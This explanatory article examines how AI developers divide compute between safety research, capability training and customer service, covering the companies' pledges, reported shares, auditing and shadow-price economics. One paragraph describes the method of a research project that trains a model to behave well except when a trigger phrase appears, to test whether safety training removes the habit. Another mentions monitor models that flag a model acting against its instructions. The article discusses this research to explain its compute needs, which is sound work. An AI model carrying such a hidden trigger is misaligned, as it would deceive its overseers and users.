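# Dividing an AI developer's compute between safety research and capability training

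## What a developer's compute is used for and why it is limited

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, need very large numbers of specialised chips, first to train a model and then to run it. The processing capacity of those chips is called compute, and it can be measured in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or as a share of a developer's installed capacity. A developer has a limited amount of compute at any moment, so a chip-hour used to train a stronger model cannot also be used to make models safer or to answer a paying customer. Economists, would-be regulators and the companies themselves have all considered how to divide these hours and how many should go to safety.

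The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to computing power equivalent to 1.74 million Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip, and Anthropic to the equivalent of 1.19 million (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). These are median estimates, and both could be off by a quarter or more. Both companies rent nearly all of this hardware from cloud providers.

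### The uses

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a working paper by the economist Li Gan (2026), is the fullest formal treatment of the problem. It divides a developer's compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Each chip-hour falls under exactly one of these uses, so the three shares add up to one.

Capability research means training stronger models and running the experiments that lead to them. The experiments use more compute than the final training runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports this finding, and Epoch had earlier estimated the same for OpenAI in 2024. A developer can therefore trim capability research by a few percent by dropping or postponing its least promising experiments, without abandoning a half-trained model.

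Customer inference means running finished models to answer outside users' requests. Developers also run their models for their own staff, and this use is growing fast. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote 90 percent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (models that write and test software on their own), valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Internal use is best counted by its purpose. An agent uses safety compute when it writes code for a safety experiment and capability compute when it speeds up a training run.

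Company accounts don't use exactly these categories, but they show the rough proportions. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion. At most $2.38 billion of that, or 27 percent, went to serving paying customers, and at most another $640 million went to serving free users. The remaining $5.93 billion or more paid for training, research and internal use, including some safety work that the breakdown does not list separately. A year earlier, the share for paying customers was as high as 44 percent. By Epoch's reading of reported figures, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference. There is therefore no standard division for a developer to copy, and one company's division can change considerably within a year.

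Safety research, the smallest of Gan's three uses, is work meant to make models less likely to cause serious harm. The amount of compute it needs varies enormously between projects. Suppose a team wants to know whether ordinary safety training would remove a dangerous habit that a model had picked up unnoticed. The team can plant such a habit by training a large model to behave well except when a certain phrase appears. It then puts the model through the full safety training and samples many thousands of answers, with and without the phrase. Since the result may depend on the model's size and the kind of training, the team has to repeat the experiment with several sizes and several kinds of training. Each repetition is a training job on a large model, so the project needs a lot of compute.

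In a project that needs little compute, researchers might test whether a trained model has an internal signal that tracks whether a statement is true. They feed it a few thousand short statements, record the numbers computed in its middle layers, and fit a simple classifier to them. A handful of chips can do this in an afternoon. Most of the labour goes into choosing the statements and checking that the classifier detects truth rather than, say, sentence length. Ten times the compute would hardly help this team, though it might let the first team answer questions it otherwise couldn't.

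### Why the stock is fixed in the short run

A developer can get more compute for safety research by buying more chips over a couple of years. Over weeks or months, it mostly works with what it has, because new capacity arrives long after the decision to buy it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of new capacity (developers often measure data centres by their power draw) and expected the first of it to come online in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026).

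The most detailed account of how a developer manages this is in the S-1 that Anthropic filed in October 2026. An S-1 is the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public.

First, Gan reports that the company procures most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before deployment. The contracts that Tom's Hardware lists from the filing fit that description. The Google contract runs to July 2033 and the Amazon contract to April 2036, and Anthropic owes the minimum payments on both whether or not it uses the capacity. Estimates of the total depend on what they include. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) gives $518 billion over a decade, with about 80 percent due regardless of use, while Mint gives $900.9 billion for long-term purchase commitments and leases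 together, most of it for compute.

A developer has some room to change its compute supply at short notice, but adding to it is expensive and depends on somebody else having chips to spare. When demand exceeds capacity, Anthropic buys short-term compute at a higher cost per unit. Its contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, also allows either side to leave on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. Occasionally a very large block comes up for rent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes how Anthropic took over an entire data centre from xAI, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, plus part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025.

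A developer's "fixed" stock of compute can still grow over time. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026, which Gan calculates as a doubling every six months. Spending is an imperfect guide to physical capacity, and Gan treats this rate as a fast case. If the stock grew at that rate, a developer that kept safety research at 5 percent of its compute would give it twice as many chip-hours after six months, but the compute for other uses would also double. The developer would still have to decide how to divide each new batch of chips.

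Anthropic also states in its S-1 that demand has exceeded capacity and that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. The claim deserves some caution because a company about to sell shares has a reason to describe itself as short of supply rather than buyers. But it is consistent with Epoch AI's observation in May 2026 that supply was tight and that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30 percent that year. The shortage may not last. Observer warns that Anthropic will be paying for idle machines if the capacity now on order arrives before there are enough customers to use it.

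In the third statement, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", meaning that any chip can do any job. It divides this pool among research, model development, customers and internal use, and plans it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", as Gan quotes the filing. This has a good deal of support in practice. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that most of the chips in one large Amazon installation served Claude's users. Anthropic used some of those chips for training runs in the evening and paused the runs during the day, when customers came back.

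Not all of a developer's compute can move freely between uses. Anthropic's pool mixes chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and software tuned for one kind doesn't necessarily run well on another. Cloud companies also sell access to Claude and to OpenAI's models through their own services. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) points out that a developer may lack the operational control to move the compute behind those services into research. Epoch estimates that this portion was roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's total in 2025. Anthropic also warns in its S-1 that it could end up with dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs at the time. Most of the pool can probably still move between uses, so safety research does compete with everything else for compute. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

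### What an hour costs, and what one more is worth

The opportunity cost of a chip-hour is the value of the best alternative use of that hour, which can be very different from the amount the developer is billed. Under a contract with a fixed minimum, the developer owes the money whether or not it uses the chips, so giving a safety team an hour that would have stood idle has almost no opportunity cost. If the hour would have served a customer, the opportunity cost is the lost sale.

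In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion of revenue and spent at most $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, or nearly seven dollars of revenue for each dollar of serving cost. If a safety project uses compute that cost Anthropic $1 million, and all of it would otherwise have served paying customers at that average, the company forgoes almost $7 million in sales. The true figure could well be lower, because partners take a cut of the revenue and the next customer may want less, or pay less, than the average one. If the compute would otherwise have gone to a capability experiment, there are no forgone sales to count. The company instead loses what the experiment would have taught it, and has to judge for itself how much that is worth.

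The important quantity is the marginal value of compute, which is the value one more unit adds to a particular use. It usually falls as that use gets more compute. Gan assumes that the value of customer services rises with the square root of the compute behind them. With 45 units, the value is √45, or about 6.71. Removing one unit lowers it to √44, a loss of 0.075, which is half the average value per unit of 0.149. If customers had only 10 units, losing one would reduce the value by 0.162, more than double the loss at 45. Gan chose the square root for the model rather than measuring it, but the pattern is plausible because the first hours of compute go to the requests people value most.

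The same reasoning applies to safety. It may be true that safety research as a whole is worth more than all the customer services put together, and also true that the next thousand chip-hours would do little for it, because the team has no experiment ready to run. The reverse can hold as well. A small programme may be starved of compute just when one large experiment would tell it a great deal. Arguments about how much safety matters in total do not settle where the next hour should go. (Economists call the gain from one extra unit of a limited resource its shadow price.)

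### What counts as safety research

The definition above is based on purpose, covering work meant to make models less likely to cause serious harm. It is hard to apply to three kinds of work.

Some projects serve safety and capability about equally. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully makes it less likely to do something its user never wanted and also makes it a better product. Capability gains from safety work are called spillover. A developer could label almost any such project either way without lying, and an outsider who could observe only the chips would have trouble disputing the label. Cloud providers can tell whether a job is training or inference, but telling safety research from capability research is harder, as Gan notes.

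Monitoring models in use is hard to classify for a different reason. A developer may have a second, smaller model read conversations as they happen and flag attempts to build a weapon, or signs that the main model is acting against its instructions. This reduces harm, but the compute it uses grows with customer traffic, and much of it repeats the same check, so it looks more like part of running the service than like research. The boundary is blurry here too, since a developer also learns from watching its models at work. Gan's model accounts for this with the assumption that half of the safety learning at the starting allocation needs no dedicated compute.

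Developers also use compute to run tests that the law or their own policies require before release. Inventing a new test for dangerous abilities is research under any definition. Running a standard set of tests on each new model is closer to a condition of selling it, because even a developer that cared only about sales would have to do it.

Whether to count routine monitoring, required tests and mixed projects as safety compute depends on the question being asked. All of them belong in a comparison of which uses of a chip-hour prevent the most harm, since a good monitor might prevent more harm than a good experiment. An estimate of how much compute a developer gives to safety beyond what its business already requires should leave out the routine monitoring and required tests, and probably count mixed projects only in part.

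The share of compute a developer spends on safety means little unless one knows what was counted as safety and which total it was divided by. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research of all kinds and 40 for serving customers. Of the research units, 3 go to projects that are clearly about safety, 2 to mixed projects and 1 to required tests. Monitoring takes 4 of the serving units. The developer could truthfully report a safety share of 3 percent (clear cases, out of all compute), 5 percent (clear cases, out of research compute) or 10 percent (all four categories, out of all compute). Anthropic estimated its own share at about 6 percent of research compute, using best-effort labels from a single week.

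### No common unit

At any given time, a developer has a stock of compute that it cannot cheaply enlarge for some months. It can move most of that stock between capability research, safety research and serving customers. If the results of all three were measured in the same unit, the rule for dividing the compute would be simple, though hard to apply. The developer would keep moving hours of compute to the use where an extra hour adds most, until no move brings a gain.

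The benefits of customer inference, capability research and safety research are measured in different units. Customer inference brings in revenue. Capability research yields a stronger model, or the same model some weeks sooner, and the value of that depends on rivals and later sales. Safety research is supposed to lower the chance of serious harm, which nobody can measure directly. Gan measures safety knowledge by how far it cuts the monthly probability of a catastrophe, but has to assume that probability. The model looks for the lowest risk within limits on the services customers may lose and on how late new capabilities may arrive, without converting lives or risk into dollars. Choosing those limits still requires someone to decide how much revenue, or how many months of progress, a given reduction in risk is worth.

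## Fixed percentages: what developers have pledged and reported

Under a fixed-share rule, a developer decides in advance what percentage of its compute goes to safety research and divides the rest as it sees fit. This lets it avoid weighing revenue, capability and safety against each other. OpenAI pledged 20 percent in 2023, and Anthropic reported in 2026 that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety. The two figures can't be compared directly because they are shares of different totals.

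### The case for a fixed share

A fixed share of compute is a simple rule because it requires only one decision, which everyone in the company can remember. Gan's model, by contrast, requires an assumed monthly probability of catastrophe before it can produce any division of compute. Outsiders can also check a fixed share, at least in principle, by comparing the promised number with the actual one.

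A fixed share also protects safety teams from short-term pressure. OpenAI's researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company told the paper that researchers who did not work on language models were often refused compute, or got too little to test their ideas, as OpenAI concentrated on improving ChatGPT. The teams that felt neglected included those building image and video generators, so this is not direct evidence about safety research. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the account and said that long-term research still received most of the company's compute. But any team whose results will only matter in a few years has to compete with product teams that need compute this month, and an executive who decides case by case can refuse a safety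 team every time without ever deciding to neglect safety. With a fixed share, the executive makes the decision once, before the urgent requests arrive.

Anthropic seems to have a rule of this kind for model development. *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a digest of a podcast interview, reports that finance chief Krishna Rao described a minimum level of compute that the company will keep for that work even if serving customers becomes harder. The digest is second-hand, so the exact terms are uncertain. If it is accurate, a developer can reserve a minimum for work it considers important enough, even when paying customers need the compute.

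### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to finding ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It announced a new team for this work, called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike.

The company disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned, and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received anything close to 20 percent (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests. One source said the shortage held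 back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team did publish experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

The sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike had written publicly, after resigning, that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", which supports their account. The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned within days. They said Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments over compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. On either account, the pledge failed at the main purpose of a fixed share, because the team still had to argue for its compute and kept losing.

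Two years later, in April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported a more specific figure in the New Yorker. According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unofficial summary of their article, they wrote that the team had received one to two percent, often on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Age matters because newer chips do more work per hour. For example, if a team had 2 percent of the chips and they ran at a third of the speed of the rest, it would have only about 0.7 percent of the processing capacity.

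In the summer of 2024, OpenAI told a group of US senators that it was still upholding its commitment to devote at least 20 percent of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period". It said the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company rather than one team. It did not tell them how much compute safety work had received so far.

The original announcement partly supports OpenAI here. It described Superalignment as the company's chief research bet but also said that many teams would contribute. Many readers thought the compute was for the Superalignment team, and OpenAI had given them reason to by announcing the two together. Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, wrote that same month that the company would dedicate 20 percent of its compute to the team.

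But OpenAI also widened the purpose of the pledge. In 2023 the compute was for "superintelligence alignment", meaning the control of future systems much more capable than people, while in 2024 it was for "AI safety", which can also include testing current models and blocking harmful requests. Kahn reports that by then Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development. OpenAI could therefore meet the 2024 version partly with tests it had to run before a release anyway.

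### How much compute OpenAI promised

The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to a fraction of only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It is unclear whether that included capacity OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent a year for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

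Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute when it made the pledge and its total doubled every year, to 200 units in the second year, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth. The table shows the percentage of each year's total that safety research would receive.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, including later purchases | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
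| 20% of the July 2023 stock in every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5% of the July 2023 stock in every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1% of the July 2023 stock for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

If the headline figure were a share of all compute, safety would receive 300 units over the four years. At 5 percent of the original stock a year, it would get 20 units, one-fifteenth as much. The gap widens if compute grows faster. Gan calculates a doubling every six months from Anthropic's spending. At that rate, 20 percent of the original stock equals 5 percent of the total in the second year and 0.3 percent in the fourth.

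The New Yorker's figure doesn't establish whether OpenAI broke its promise. If it is a share of the company's total compute at the time, the team received less than it would have if OpenAI had spread the pledge evenly, at 5 percent of the July 2023 stock a year. Growth during those months can't explain the difference, because even if the total had already doubled, 2 percent of it would be only 4 percent of the July 2023 stock. But the figure is compatible with a plan that left most of the compute for the fourth year, and with OpenAI's claim that other teams' safety work counts too. On those terms, OpenAI could say until July 2027 that it was on course.

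The evidence is therefore strong that the Superalignment team did not get the compute its members expected, but much weaker that OpenAI violated the literal wording of its commitment. This does little to help OpenAI's case, because a commitment that can't be judged broken for four years could not protect a team that needed compute in the first year. A developer could avoid this problem by promising a percentage of its current total compute, recalculated every quarter, and writing the resulting number of chip-hours into the same budget that covers its other teams.

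### Anthropic's 6 percent

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how the company allocates compute, how much research its models do and how well it oversees them. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development (R&D) in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety. Safety here included alignment (getting models to act as intended), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

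According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it counted projects as capability work if they advanced safety and capability equally. If such mixed projects used another 4 percent of research compute, for example, counting half of that as safety would raise the share from 6 percent to 8, and counting all of it would raise it to 10.

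Short-term changes in total research compute can also distort a one-week measurement. Suppose safety research uses 6 of 100 units of research compute, and the company then borrows 50 units from customer inference for a large training run. The safety share drops to 4 percent, although safety research still uses 6 units. Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly, and a series covering many months would even out such swings.

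Anthropic also published a figure of 12 percent, which news organisations have interpreted differently. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives it as safety's share of "AI-driven" R&D, the research that AI itself carries out. The Indian Express and the Israeli newspaper Globes, in *אנתרופיק מציגה*, interpreted it the same way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead reports that AI-driven research took 12 percent of all R&D compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote for Bloomberg that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. That is imprecise about both what counted as safety work and which total the percentages refer to, but it treats 12 percent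 as a safety share. The 12 percent is very probably the share of AI-driven research compute that went to safety, since only EconoTimes interprets it as something other than a safety share, and it published more than a month after the others.

If so, AI-driven work used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute. If research compute totaled 100 units, 6 would be for safety. If AI-driven work used 50 units, the 12 percent of it that went to safety would be 6 units, which is all the safety compute. If it used 25 units, 3 would go to safety, and the other 3 safety units would be 4 percent of the remaining 75. AI-driven work would then make up half of safety compute but only about a quarter of capability compute.

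This difference could arise because the largest training runs use enormous amounts of compute for capability and may not count as AI-driven. It doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's models prefer safety work or that managers steer them towards it. The 12 percent is not a better estimate of the company's overall safety share, and adding it to the 6 percent would count the same compute twice.

### Converting to a share of all compute

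Anthropic's figure of 6 percent is a share of R&D compute, so comparing it with a pledge about total compute requires multiplying it by R&D's share of the total. Safety gets 3 percent of all compute if R&D takes half, and 4.4 percent if R&D takes 73 percent. The 73 percent is what remains of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 after subtracting the most it could have spent on serving paying customers. Subtracting the cost of serving free users as well leaves about 66 percent for R&D, which lowers the safety share to 4 percent. These conversions are rough because they combine half a year's spending with a single week's compute use and treat all internal use as R&D.

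*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a hypothetical company whose figures happen to fall in the same range. The company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability R&D, 4 percent for other R&D, 21 percent to serve customers and 4 percent to run models that check for misuse, and the remaining 7 percent is idle. If all of the other R&D were safety research, the company could report a safety share of 4 percent of all compute or about 6 percent of R&D compute.

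The choice of denominator matters even more when the division between research and customers changes. Suppose a developer promises 6 percent of research compute to safety and then moves 20 of its 100 units from research to customers, taking research from 70 units to 50. It can then cut safety compute from 4.2 units to 3 without breaking its promise. Promising a percentage of all compute would have prevented that cut, but it would also give safety teams more compute whenever the company bought chips to serve customers, whether or not the teams could use it.

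### Larger figures from OpenAI and from outside

Chen told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that OpenAI had moved 5 to 10 percent of its compute towards safety. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, so the shift would amount to 87,000 to 174,000 of them, and probably more as the stock grew. That would be much more than the Superalignment team ever received. But Chen's figure describes a change, and calculating the resulting safety share would also require knowing the share before the change, what OpenAI counts as safety, and whether the change is permanent.

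Monitoring could account for much of it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported in August that OpenAI had introduced new safety monitoring and paused some of its training. If the 20 percent is relative to the work being monitored, every 100 chip-hours of work need another 20 for monitoring, so monitoring uses 20 of every 120 chip-hours, or about 17 percent. If monitored work and its monitors together use half of OpenAI's compute, monitoring uses about 8 percent of the total, which is within the range Chen gave. OpenAI may also have moved compute to other safety work. Monitoring could prevent serious harm, but it would not give alignment researchers more chips for experiments.

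In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for a much higher share, at least a third of R&D budgets, to go to safety. If that proposal were applied to compute, Anthropic would have to raise its measured share more than fivefold. R&D uses 66 to 73 percent of the company's compute, so a third of R&D compute would be 22 to 24 percent of the total. The additional 18 to 20 percentage points would have to come from capability research or from serving customers.

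A developer could follow the proposal and spend a third of its budget on safety without giving safety a third of its compute. Suppose its R&D budget is $100 million, with $70 million for compute and $30 million for staff. If it spent $15 million on safety researchers and a little over $18 million on compute for them, safety would receive a third of the total budget and half of the staff budget, but only 26 percent of the compute. A developer might choose this split if it thinks safety research needs people more than chips.

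One-third and 20 percent are both round numbers, which are somewhat useful because people remember them and notice when a company drops them. Choosing one can express a judgement that current spending is far too low, but it gives a developer no way to know whether 25 percent would have been enough or whether even 40 percent would be too little. Anyone setting a legally required minimum share would have to choose a number in the same way.

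### Whether outsiders can check the number

Developers can measure where their compute goes in some detail. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its model Astra after early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports, from the company's own figures, that the processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent within a week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the decline. Astra-class models had therefore held about a quarter of the compute covered by these figures, and the total fell by about 2 percent.

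So OpenAI can track its allocation week by week and change it quickly. The episode also shows that cutting one use of compute doesn't automatically increase the safety share. Most of the compute freed by the restriction went to other models, and some of it may have been used for ordinary capability work.

Establishing the purpose of each job is harder. Dean and Larsen propose that developers log every job with the chips it used, its owner and the code or data involved. Developers would then convert chip use into a common unit and sort the jobs into capability and other work. They would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify it. Dean and Larsen designed this system to verify a slowdown in capability research, but much of it could also be used to verify the share of compute spent on safety.

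The published report would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capability research, with larger projects more likely to appear. If mislabelled projects used a tenth of the compute in this category, the chance that the sample would miss them all would be 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. If they used only 2 percent, the sample would miss them more than half the time. The auditor would also have to recognise a capability project from its description, which may be difficult if the company has described it cleverly.

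A small safety share is also hard to verify. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak against a company with strong reasons to cheat, but argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If this means 6 percent of total compute, the error is larger than the 4 percent that their example company devotes to R&D other than capability work. With that margin, an auditor could confirm a large cut in capability research but could not reliably tell a safety share of 3 percent from one of 6 percent.

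Clear rules for classifying mixed work would reduce disputes. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest counting work as capability research when in doubt, because a company under pressure will look for ways to describe it as something else. Anthropic takes a similar approach to evenly mixed projects. This makes it harder to inflate a safety share, but it also gives a developer less credit for safety research that improves its products. A developer that wants to raise its reported share may neglect useful mixed projects in favour of less useful ones that are easier to classify.

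### Objections to using a percentage at all

As OpenAI's reply to the senators suggests, a percentage reserved for one safety team can miss much of a company's safety work, which may happen in many teams, including those that train models and those that run them for customers. A company could even lower that team's share while improving safety overall, by moving its members and their projects into the teams that build the models. Counting safety work across the whole company solves this problem but makes it easier to raise the figure by relabelling existing work. A developer that reports 5 percent one year and 15 percent the next may have tripled its safety efforts, or it may have started counting monitoring and required tests.

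A company could use both measures, guaranteeing a dedicated team enough compute for projects that no product team would support and reporting all safety work by purpose. The guarantee would have protected a group like Superalignment even if the company-wide figure was in dispute. The report would show whether other teams were also doing safety work. The two figures would overlap, so the company would have to publish them separately rather than add them together.

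Another objection is that compute may not be what limits safety research. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training the most advanced models, so safety's share of compute does not measure total effort. A team studying a model's internal signals may need another good researcher far more than another thousand chips. Some safety teams would also have trouble using a large allocation. If OpenAI had given a team of 25 people 5 percent of the compute it had at the end of 2025, each member would have had the equivalent of almost 3,500 H100s.

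The objection is weaker for teams that need to train large models. One of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute had held back the Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas, and the executives who refused the team's requests for compute could have tested that claim by granting a few. AI-driven research may weaken the objection further, because a small team can use much more compute if models can write the code and run the experiments. The Indian Express reported that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal research and engineering platform at any one time in August 2026. Human researchers still have to choose good questions and check the answers, so compute won't become the only limit, but a percentage that would have been wasteful in 2023 might be reasonable a few years later.

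The most serious problem with a fixed percentage is that it does not depend on what the next hour of compute would achieve. A constant share is exactly right under some conditions. Suppose the value of safety research is the square root of its compute, and the value of everything else is three times the square root of the remaining compute. With 100 units, the best division gives safety 10 and other uses 90, because one more unit would then add about 0.158 in either place. With 200 units, the best division is 20 and 180. The best share is 10 percent for any total, because returns to both kinds of work diminish at the same rate.

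Suppose the safety team has only enough useful experiments ready to use 12 units when the total reaches 200. It still receives 20 units under the fixed share, so 8 go to experiments that teach it nothing or sit idle while customers wait. A month later, an alarming test result can create a need for 40 units of follow-up work when the rule provides only 20. The executives can grant an exception, but then they are back to deciding case by case, and the safety team has to persuade them again.

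A developer can reduce the waste by guaranteeing safety teams their percentage without requiring them to use it all. Safety teams could lend unused hours to other teams and reclaim the same number later, without losing any of the next quarter's allocation. They would then have less reason to fill their quota with pointless experiments, and could save compute for a month when they needed more than their share. To decide when safety should get more than the guaranteed percentage, the company would still have to compare what another hour of compute would achieve in each use.

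## The shadow price of compute

A developer has divided its compute optimally when one more unit would add the same value in every use that receives any. That value is the shadow price of compute, the amount the developer would gain from having one more unit. The rule is easy to derive but much harder to apply to safety research, because the developer first has to decide what a reduction in risk is worth.

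### Deriving the rule

Suppose a developer has K units of compute and gives c units to capability research, s to safety research and i to customers. Let C(c), S(s) and U(i) be the values of the three uses, and assume for now that these values are measured in the same unit. The developer wants to maximize C(c) + S(s) + U(i), subject to c + s + i = K.

The usual method replaces the limit on compute with a charge. Write λ for a charge per unit, known as the multiplier, and consider

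C(c) + S(s) + U(i) + λ(K − c − s − i).

If the developer uses exactly K units, the last term is zero and the expression equals the total value. If it uses more, it pays λ for each extra unit. The developer can now look at each use separately and expand it until one more unit adds exactly λ. In symbols,

C′(c) = S′(s) = U′(i) = λ,

where the prime stands for marginal value. The last step is to choose λ so that the three amounts add up to K. If the charge is too low, the uses together take more than K, and if it is too high, some compute stands idle.

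A division of compute with unequal marginal values can't be the best one. If another unit would add 0.3 in safety research and 0.2 in capability training, moving a unit from capability to safety raises the total by about 0.1. The developer can keep moving compute this way until the marginal values are equal. A small extra amount of compute then adds λ per unit wherever it goes, so the multiplier λ is also the shadow price of compute.

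All this assumes that the marginal value of compute falls as a use receives more of it. If it rises, the division that equalizes marginal values can be the worst one rather than the best.

Gan derives the same condition for the three uses. The marginal value of safety compute in that model is the extra safety knowledge it produces, weighted by the danger still ahead. The marginal value of customer compute is the extra services it provides, weighted by the multiplier on the service budget, which caps the services customers may lose for the sake of safety. The danger still ahead shrinks over time while the multiplier stays constant, which affects when a developer should use its safety compute.

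### An example with square roots

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute for research and no customers to serve. Its total value is 4√c + b√s, where c is the compute used for capability training, s is the compute used for safety research, and b is the weight on safety. Quadrupling the compute in either use doubles the value of that use. The marginal value of compute is 2/√c for capability and b/(2√s) for safety, and the two are equal when s/c = b²/16.

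| Weight on safety (b) | Safety compute | Capability compute | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 98.5 | 0.202 |
| 1 | 5.9 | 94.1 | 0.206 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 0.224 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 0.283 |

With b = 1 and 100 units of compute, the best attainable total is 41.231. One more unit would raise it to 41.437, and this increase of 0.206 is the shadow price in the table.

Doubling b from 1 to 2 more than triples safety compute but raises the shadow price by only 8 percent. Two executives could therefore agree closely on what a unit of compute is worth to the company and still disagree widely about how much safety research should get. Better information about chip prices would do little to resolve their disagreement, which is mostly about b.

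The weight b combines a judgement about how much risk a given amount of safety research removes with a judgement about how much removing that risk is worth. Believing that safety research is twice as effective would double b, and so would believing that a catastrophe would be twice as bad. Experiments can help estimate effectiveness but can't settle how bad a catastrophe would be, so it helps to ask people who disagree about b which judgement they disagree about.

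A moderate error in the weight b does limited damage in this example. If the right weight is 2 and the developer acts on 1, its total is 43.66 instead of 44.72, which is about as bad as losing 5 of its 100 units of compute. If the right weight is 4 and it acts on 1, the mistake is as bad as losing more than a quarter of its compute. People who argue about whether safety should get 6 percent of compute or 20 percent (the best shares for weights of 1 and 2) may have less at stake than they think, but only if the right weight is in that range.

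### Uses that get nothing

In the square-root example, safety research receives some compute whenever b is positive, however small. Gan's model has the same property. Under a square root, the first small amount of compute in any use is very valuable for its size, so it is always worth providing, though real projects don't have to behave this way.

Suppose the value of safety research is instead b × ln(1 + s), where ln is the natural logarithm. The first small amount of compute given to safety adds b per unit. If all 100 units go to capability research, the last of them adds 2/√100, or 0.2. With b = 0.15, moving even a little compute to safety would lose more value than it gains, so the best plan gives safety none. Economists call this a corner solution. In the best plan, every use that gets compute has a marginal value equal to the shadow price, and any use that gets none has a marginal value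 at or below it.

A use of compute can also have an upper limit. A safety team may have only enough researchers to run 20 units' worth of experiments. The 20th unit can then be worth far more than the shadow price of compute, even though a 21st would be worth nothing to the team.

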